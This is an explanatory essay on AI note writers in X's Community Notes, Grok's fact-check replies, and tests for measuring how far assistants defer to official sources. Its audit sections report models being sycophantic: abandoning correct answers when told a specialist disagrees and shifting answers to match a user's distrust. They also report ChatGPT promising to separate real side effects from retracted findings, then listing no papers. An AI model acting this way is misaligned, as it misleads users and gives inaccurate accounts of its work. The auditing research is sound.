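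Having people and AI write together has worked less well so far. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions written by early May. The suggestions made notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But X displayed these notes less often than notes by people or AI writers alone, mainly because too few people took part. Each new version counts as a new note, so it needs new ratings.

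### A note writer for the midterms

Renée DiResta, who had studied the failed notes on the Los Angeles vote count, built an AI note writer for the November 2026 elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how it watches for note requests about US elections, looks for evidence and drafts corrections. Several models check each other's work, and DiResta approves every note before submission.

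The program had trouble finding official evidence because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. So do social media platforms, where election officials often post their explanations. A person can read an official's Facebook post about a suspicious-looking video, but the program may not find the explanation until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. It then cites that secondary source instead of the official.

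If an election office blocks an assistant that searches the web but a partisan blog doesn't, the assistant may never find the office's answer, no matter how highly it ranks official sources. An agency that wants assistants to report its position accurately has to let them read its website.

New rumours are harder still, because some are true and somebody has to investigate. If a video seems to show a worker destroying ballots, the people at that polling place may be the only ones who know what happened, and they are busy on Election Day. An AI writer can quickly look up when a polling station closes, but it can't interview the worker.

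A good correction may also fail to win over both sides, as happened with the notes that people and AI writers submitted on the Los Angeles rumour. More AI writers can't solve this problem, since those notes had enough ratings. DiResta still values the consensus rule because it gives corrections legitimacy among people who distrust institutions.

### Whether the crowd is still independent

Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all the notes X displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. A small group had always written a large share of the notes. In 2024, the most productive 7.5% of contributors wrote half of the helpful ones, according to Indicator. But 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote notes in a typical month that year, so 7.5% was more than 2,000 people.

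Indicator described the people behind the AI accounts as hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues later disclosed that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and DiResta reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. People who adopted Community Notes to escape the judgement of a few institutions now get about half of their notes from X. DiResta also reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, helped spread the Los Angeles rumour.

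AI note writers with different owners can still share a model. Li and Bakker's AI writer used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write its notes but Grok to search for evidence, so Grok's selection of sources affected the evidence GPT-5-mini received. In the same study, 2.6% of the human notes linked to a Grok answer, so some people rely on it too. Two notes that agree may therefore come from the same Grok search.

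The shift to AI also changes which authorities the notes rely on:

| Source cited | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Posts on X | 4.2% | 18.7% |

Li and Bakker's AI writer deferred to established publishers more than the volunteers did. Its sources also scored higher in expert ratings of reliability, so this deference probably improves the average note, but it is less helpful for catching institutional errors. If AI writers had existed in April 2020 and had relied on the World Health Organization, they could have added notes to posts that correctly said COVID-19 was airborne, saying that it was not.

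The usual reply is that people still decide what appears. Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, and that it matters much less who drafts them. There is some evidence for this. An AI writer drafted the false note about MSNBC's footage of the "No Kings" protest, and raters never approved it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), raters also stopped notes by AI writers that thought Donald Trump was no longer president. (Senator Ted Cruz still relied on a screenshot of the MSNBC note in a post that has since disappeared.)

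Raters from different sides also don't respond to AI notes in the same way. In Li and Bakker's main model, the AI note's advantage depends on the rater's viewpoint *v*, which is negative for people who rate like the left and positive for people who rate like the right:

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

On a scale from 0 to 1, a centrist rates an AI note about 0.10 higher than a human one. The advantage is also 0.10 at *v* = −0.5 but only 0.01 at +0.5, and further to the right the formula predicts a preference for human notes. Right-leaning raters as a group still rated AI notes slightly higher. If the AI writer's choice of sources began to alienate one side, the bridging formula would hide its notes.

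The reply therefore works well for bad notes that some raters can recognise, but not for notes that nobody proposes, because raters can choose only from what writers submit. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. If most AI writers rely on the same mistaken agency, they are unlikely to propose a note that contradicts the agency, and without a proposal raters would have no such note to approve.

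People who notice the mistake can still write that note. Purnell found that the number of human notes stayed roughly stable through March 2026, and in June 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. But there are signs that AI has replaced some successful human notes. If the daily number of helpful notes rose from 100 to 186 and the Community Writer wrote 52% of the 186, people wrote at most 89. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months.

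SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, so outsiders can check its instructions, but they can't tell from a prompt which sources Grok prefers. A better test would use X's public data to compare how often the writer proposes notes on Musk's posts and on similar posts by other people. X could also reserve some of its raters' attention for writers with other owners and models, even if their hit rates were a little lower. Li and Bakker took a simpler precaution by telling their program to look for sources from across the political spectrum.

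### Using the principle in an assistant's own answers

An assistant could use bridging to choose its wording by drafting several answers, predicting how readers with opposed views would rate each one, and giving the user the draft that both sides would accept. *Supernotes* (2024) tried this with Community Notes. A language model combined the existing notes on a post into new ones, and a second model, trained to predict helpfulness, scored the results. Participants rated the combined notes higher than the best existing note for helpfulness, sources, clarity and tone, and the Community Notes algorithm also scored them higher.

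This experiment used recruited participants and measured helpfulness. Helpfulness ratings can reward an evasive answer, as the table of draft notes on vaccines shows. A developer can avoid much of this problem by having the assistant establish the facts first and use predicted agreement only to choose between accurate answers. In the vaccine example, the assistant would discard the advice to talk to a doctor because it doesn't answer the question, then choose the polite correction over the blunt one.

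Citing a displayed note as evidence is more straightforward, since the note normally links to a source that the assistant can read. The assistant should also check who wrote the note. X's page for each note reveals the writer if it was an AI. If Grok cites a note that it drafted, the raters' approval adds some evidence, but the note and the answer are not independent findings.

### Grok's answers under posts

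Users of X often reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok usually posts an answer within seconds. Nobody rates the answer before it appears. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

In the same research, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a slightly lower figure for Grok, about 54%.

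That doesn't prove Grok is as accurate as a fact-checker. With only 188 posts, chance alone could move the result by about seven points in either direction. Two people can also disagree because one chose "misleading" and the other "false", while Grok may disagree because it has invented something. It would be better to compare Grok with the majority verdict of the three fact-checkers and to count serious errors separately. SpaceXAI has since released newer models, so the figure for Grok 3 may understate what Grok can do now.

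Grok's speed is useful, but Grok often answers before anyone has investigated a claim, and Full Fact found that most of the assistants' major errors came at that stage. Some raters would at least have to approve a note on the same post before it appeared. But most of Grok's answers reach few people, according to an analysis of 169,137 exchanges cited in *Fact-check?*, so a wrong answer usually does less damage than a wrong note would.

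The same analysis found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and the posts that get notes, so the two systems could complement each other. X already connects them by using questions to Grok to help decide which posts to offer to AI note writers. But if Grok's first answer is wrong, another version of Grok may then write the note. The Community Writer would be a better check if a different company's model handled the posts that Grok had already assessed.

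### Which questions suit a crowd

Crowd rating works best when an ordinary person can settle the question by opening a link. Raters can see that a photograph appeared in a newspaper in 2017, that a quotation is missing from a speech, or that a law says something different from what a politician claims. They are also good at recognizing jokes, which AI writers often miss. Li and Bakker's AI writer had its clearest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on AI-generated media, which can require special detection tools.

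A question needs specialists when the cited source takes expertise to read. A rater who opened the Danish study of aluminium in vaccines could find the raised risk that the CDC quotes and reasonably conclude that a note citing it was accurate. Raters on both sides of politics could miss that the study made enough comparisons to produce such a result by chance. On such questions, an assistant should start from a good review by people who know the methods. It should use crowd ratings, if at all, to check whether its explanation is clear.

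Some questions need both specialists and a varied crowd of raters. When a health agency changes its advice, specialists can judge whether new evidence supports the change, while the crowd can show whether people who distrust the agency understand the explanation. For an election rumour, the specialist may be a county clerk who has no scientific training but knows why the vote totals changed at midnight. An assistant needs the clerk's account first, and raters can then help it find wording that voters of both parties will believe.

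## Testing an assistant for too much and too little deference

An auditor can measure how much an assistant defers without seeing its training data or hidden instructions. They need claims that authorities have made, a judgement of how well the evidence supported each one, and enough repeated answers to account for random variation. Four tests cover most of what an auditor needs to check: swapping the name on a claim, replaying past disputes, changing an official page, and timing a correction.

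### Scoring the two errors

Over-deference and under-deference need separate scores:

over-deference rate = clear official errors the assistant accepted / all clear official errors in the test

under-deference rate = well-supported official claims the assistant rejected / all well-supported official claims in the test

A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between two assistants. In this invented example, each of them judges 100 official claims, of which 90 are well supported and 10 are clear errors:

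| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Official errors accepted | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Supported claims rejected | 0 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Over-deference rate | 100% | 20% |
| Under-deference rate | 0% | 9% |

Assistant A never questions anything, yet it is as accurate as B. Accuracy also depends on which claims the auditor picks. With 50 supported claims and 50 errors, A would score 50% and B about 86%, although neither had changed its behaviour. The two rates would stay the same. A developer can combine them with estimates of how often a particular authority errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

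The auditor should label a claim by the evidence available when the assistant had to judge it. If an agency made a reasonable claim that later turned out to be false, an assistant that accepted it at the time did not over-defer. The auditor should leave claims with unclear evidence out of the rates of over-deference and under-deference, but can still use them to check whether the assistant was too confident.

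Ten errors from official sources are too few to estimate how often an assistant accepts such errors. If it accepts 4 of 10, its true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 69%. If it accepts 40 of 100, the range narrows to 31% to 50%.

An auditor could prepare and run the tests like this:

1. Write a rule for choosing claims and apply it before checking which side turned out to be right.
2. Ask specialists to label each claim from the evidence, with the names of the sources removed.
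3. Deposit the claims, labels and marking rules with a third party. (Publishing them early would let developers train on them.)
4. Record the model version, the date, the settings and whether search is on.
5. Ask each question in several wordings, and repeat each wording about ten times in new conversations.
6. Have graders mark the answers without knowing which version of a case produced them.
7. Report both rates for each subject, with their margins of error.

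### Swapping the source

In the simplest test, the assistant reads the same claim and evidence several times, with only the named source changed. One version might name a health ministry, another an anonymous forum user, and a third no source at all. Schuster and colleagues' source-preference measure shows how much the answers shift, but an auditor also needs to know whether the shift made them better or worse.

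*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) measured both too much and too little deference. Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist.

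In another version the specialist also gave a short argument. GPT-4o-mini had started with 91.8% of its answers right. It then corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but abandoned 27.7% of its right ones, so its accuracy changed by

0.082 × 0.700 − 0.918 × 0.277 ≈ −0.197

or about 20 points. To avoid losing accuracy, GPT-4o-mini would have had to change its wrong answers at 0.918 / 0.082 ≈ 11 times the rate for its right ones. The actual ratio was 2.5.

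The number of changed answers is a poor measure of harm. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answers more often when the source was labeled a specialist than when it was labeled anonymous, with no clear effect on its accuracy. Newer models seem less sensitive to the label. When both sources gave identical arguments, the word "specialist" raised the share of changed answers by 4 to 6 percentage points in three older models and by an average of 2 points in four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. Tang and Lin tested the two groups separately, so the comparison is rough.

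Some sensitivity to the source is desirable. When the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. An auditor can test this more precisely by giving the source a track record, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) did. An assistant should defer more to a source that has been right 95% of the time than to one that has been right 60%.

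Any extra sentence in a prompt might change an answer, so *Authority Bias in Language Models* also tested a factual note in the same format as the endorsement. The note changed at most 2.9% of answers, so the much larger effect of a "verified source" came from the endorsement itself.

The claims should also vary in strength. In *Confident but Conflicted*, four models moved slightly towards clearly false health claims as the source became more authoritative, up to the WHO. When claims were worded in absolute terms, a more authoritative source moved the models further away from them. An average over all the claims could be near zero and hide both effects.

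Finally, the auditor should ask separately whether the claim is true and whether the argument for it is sound, because the author's expertise is a fair reason to believe the conclusion but doesn't make up for a gap in the reasoning. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that naming a different source changes how models rate the same argument.

### Replaying past disputes

In this kind of test, the assistant gets only the documents that existed on a certain date and has to say what it would have concluded. A file for March 30, 2020 might contain the WHO's statement that COVID-19 was not airborne, the case analysis behind it, the laboratory study of fine particles, and the first newspaper report on the choir outbreak.

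The marking rule can come from *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), which judges each claim by what people could reasonably have known at the cutoff date. By that rule, an assistant should get full marks for calling airborne transmission a real possibility. It should lose marks for calling airborne transmission the main route, even though that answer would have been closer to the truth than the WHO's position.

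The file also needs disputes that the authorities won, such as the one between doctors and Linus Pauling over vitamin C and colds. If an auditor used only famous errors by authorities, such as doctors' dismissal of the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, an assistant that always sided with the dissenter would get a perfect score.

This mistake is easy to make in hindsight, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget most of the others. A fixed rule for choosing cases helps. For example, the auditor could include every objection that specialists published to a health agency's guidance in a given year, whether or not it proved correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem with forecasting tests. Researchers who write questions from later news reports will ask little about companies that have since closed, so the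 choice of questions reveals part of the outcome.

Search engines can also reveal the outcome, even when the auditor limits the results by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked this on about 390 forecasting questions. Google returned at least one page with important information from after the date limit for 71% of them, and DuckDuckGo for 81%. Some pages had an old date but newer text, and others had links to recent stories beside the article. These leaks made a model look much better at forecasting, lowering its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect) from 0.24 to 0.10.

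*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds more filters, including a model that screens search results and a block on sites that publish the outcomes. Saved copies of pages from the time are even safer.

It is harder to deal with what the model already knows. Any current assistant learned in training that COVID-19 is airborne, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore later knowledge fails because it can't reliably judge which of its knowledge is later. An auditor has several imperfect ways round this:

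- **Estimate the advantage.** *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's errors on questions settled before and after its training data ends. It allows for difficulty, for example by using what human forecasters expected at the time, and adjusts the model's score for the leak.
- **Use a model trained on old text.** *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one and checks it for later knowledge with 2,344 dated events. This could show whether a model without hindsight can spot an official error, but not how a commercial assistant behaves.
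- **Ask now and mark later.** The auditor records what assistants conclude about today's disputes and waits for better evidence. This removes hindsight almost completely, but it may take years.

*Matter-of-Fact* (2025) comes fairly close to this test. In it, models judge whether materials science claims are feasible, using evidence from before each claim. They did about equally well on claims from before and after their training data ended, which suggests that memory helped them little. But few of these claims involve an authority that might be wrong, so the benchmark can't measure deference.

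### Changing an official page

An assistant that weighs evidence should hardly change its conclusion when an official body rewrites a page without learning anything new. The auditor can test this by supplying different versions of the same page:

| Version | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| The original | Give its usual answer |
| A new conclusion with the same studies | Mention the change but keep its own conclusion |
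| A new conclusion with a large new trial | Move towards the new conclusion |
| The same conclusion in new words | Give its usual answer |

The version with the new trial matters because an assistant that never changed its answer would pass all the others. The auditor would have to invent that trial, so a made-up drug is a better subject than a real vaccine.

Nobody seems to have publicly run this test or one that replays past disputes with authorities. The CDC created a natural opportunity when it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. Almost eleven months later, Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reported that ChatGPT still told users that, on the best available evidence, the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. That is reassuring, but the check was informal and had no matching answers from before the change, so it can't show whether ChatGPT had become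 less definite.

An assistant's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the page an auditor edits. On September 29, 2026, the day the US government launched its assistant, America.gov, it told users that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. AFP's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that a day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". AFP could not establish whether the administration had changed the settings. If an auditor had edited a page between the two answers, the edit would have looked like the cause of the change.

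The auditor can guard against this by showing the assistant the original page again at the end. If the assistant doesn't return to its original answer, something other than the page has probably changed. America.gov would be a good assistant to test because, as Gounder notes, its answers are supposed to come "only from official government sources", so it has little to check a bad official page against.

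### Timing a correction

Some of the harm from an error depends on how long it lasts, so the last test measures a delay:

delay = day the assistant's answer becomes right and stays right − day the correction became public

The auditor asks the same questions every day, starting as soon as a journal announces a retraction or publishes an important trial. Answers vary from one run to the next, so "stays right" could mean correct answers in nine runs out of ten for a week. Running the test with search on and off would show whether the assistant found the correction online or learned it in training.

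The auditor should choose retracted papers with unreliable results. A researcher quoted in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* points out that a paper retracted for plagiarism may still contain valid information. The auditor should also include sound papers to catch an assistant that calls everything retracted.

Existing studies test whether models recognise retractions, and show again why one accuracy figure isn't enough. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers and 34,070 sound ones. The models denied the retraction in 82% to 88% of cases. They made only 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text of the sound papers. A model that always answered "not retracted" would be 99.5% accurate on this collection but would find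 no retractions.

The chatbots in another study had nearly the opposite problem. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers on average and wrongly called many sound papers retracted. The false positive rate was about 4.5% for most authors and almost 18% for Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with an exceptional number of retractions. The chatbots were apparently judging Boldt's papers partly by his name.

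Models may also use a retracted paper in an answer without mentioning the retraction. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. These models are now old, and an assistant that looks up each paper could do far better.

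In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical guidelines. For each change, they gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, but only 77.9% of its answers included everything that had changed. Since 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct, many of the incomplete ones left out details without giving wrong advice.

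A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice, and in 3.0% of cases where the advice was entirely new. Telling the model to put the revised evidence first reduced the overall rate from 5.9% to 4.3%.

Those models were given the new evidence, whereas *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on what they had learned in training. It used 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as researchers published new reviews. All eight models matched the outdated answers better than the current ones.

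None of these studies measures the delay. The test of 21 chatbots included a second round with seven of them three months later, which found differences, but the papers had been retracted long before. Measuring the delay would require questioning chatbots repeatedly from the day a paper is retracted.

### Checking stated confidence

To check whether an assistant copies official bodies' overconfidence, the auditor collects claims that it made with the same stated confidence and counts how many hold. If it gave 50 claims 90% confidence and 41 hold, then

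41 / 50 = 82%, and 90% − 82% = 8 points

so the assistant is overconfident by 8 points. Chance could explain a gap of this size, because a perfectly calibrated assistant would do this badly about 6% of the time. If 410 out of 500 claims held, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Dividing the claims by whether the assistant agreed with an authority shows where the overconfidence comes from. The 50 claims might divide like this:

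| | Claims | Held | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the authority | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Departed from the authority | 20 | 13 | 65% |

This assistant's confidence is about right when it agrees with an authority and much too high when it disagrees. It should disagree less often or sound less sure when it does. If the rows were reversed, it would be trusting authorities too much. An auditor would need several times as many claims to be confident of either conclusion.

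### Graders and users

Zeng and colleagues' test counts every updated guideline as correct, so it can't detect over-deference to a bad one. Other tests that use official advice as the answer key have the same limitation.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which uses 596 short conversations to check whether models follow 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

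According to *model spec evals*, OpenAI's code reports a separate score for the truth-seeking section, but neither source gives a score for deference. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, and they cover simple everyday situations. It also measures agreement with OpenAI's Spec, so if the Spec asked for too much deference, a model that deferred too much would get a high score.

An outside auditor can recruit graders from both sides of a dispute, show them the evidence without the authors' names, and publish how often the graders disagree. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. Zeng and colleagues had two clinicians assess 300 answers for this purpose.

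Auditors can also mistake agreement with the user for independence from experts. To separate them, the auditor keeps the evidence the same and changes only what the user says about the agency:

| What the user says | Answers that depart from the agency |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the agency | 10% |
| "I trust this agency" | 5% |
| "I don't trust this agency" | 45% |

In these invented results, most of the assistant's departures follow the user's opinion, but it would look independent if tested only with distrustful users. The user's message must not contain new facts, since those could be a good reason to change the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that when a user merely reported that a tool had returned a false answer, most models moved nearly as much as when they received the tool's result directly.

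An assistant that resists the user can still give a poor answer. Ross and her colleagues pressed ChatGPT for reasons to refuse the measles vaccine, and it mostly resisted. But when they asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, it promised to distinguish real side effects from retracted findings and then listed no papers. A grader who checked only whether ChatGPT gave in would have given it full marks, so the marking rules should also cover whether the assistant supplied the evidence the user asked for.
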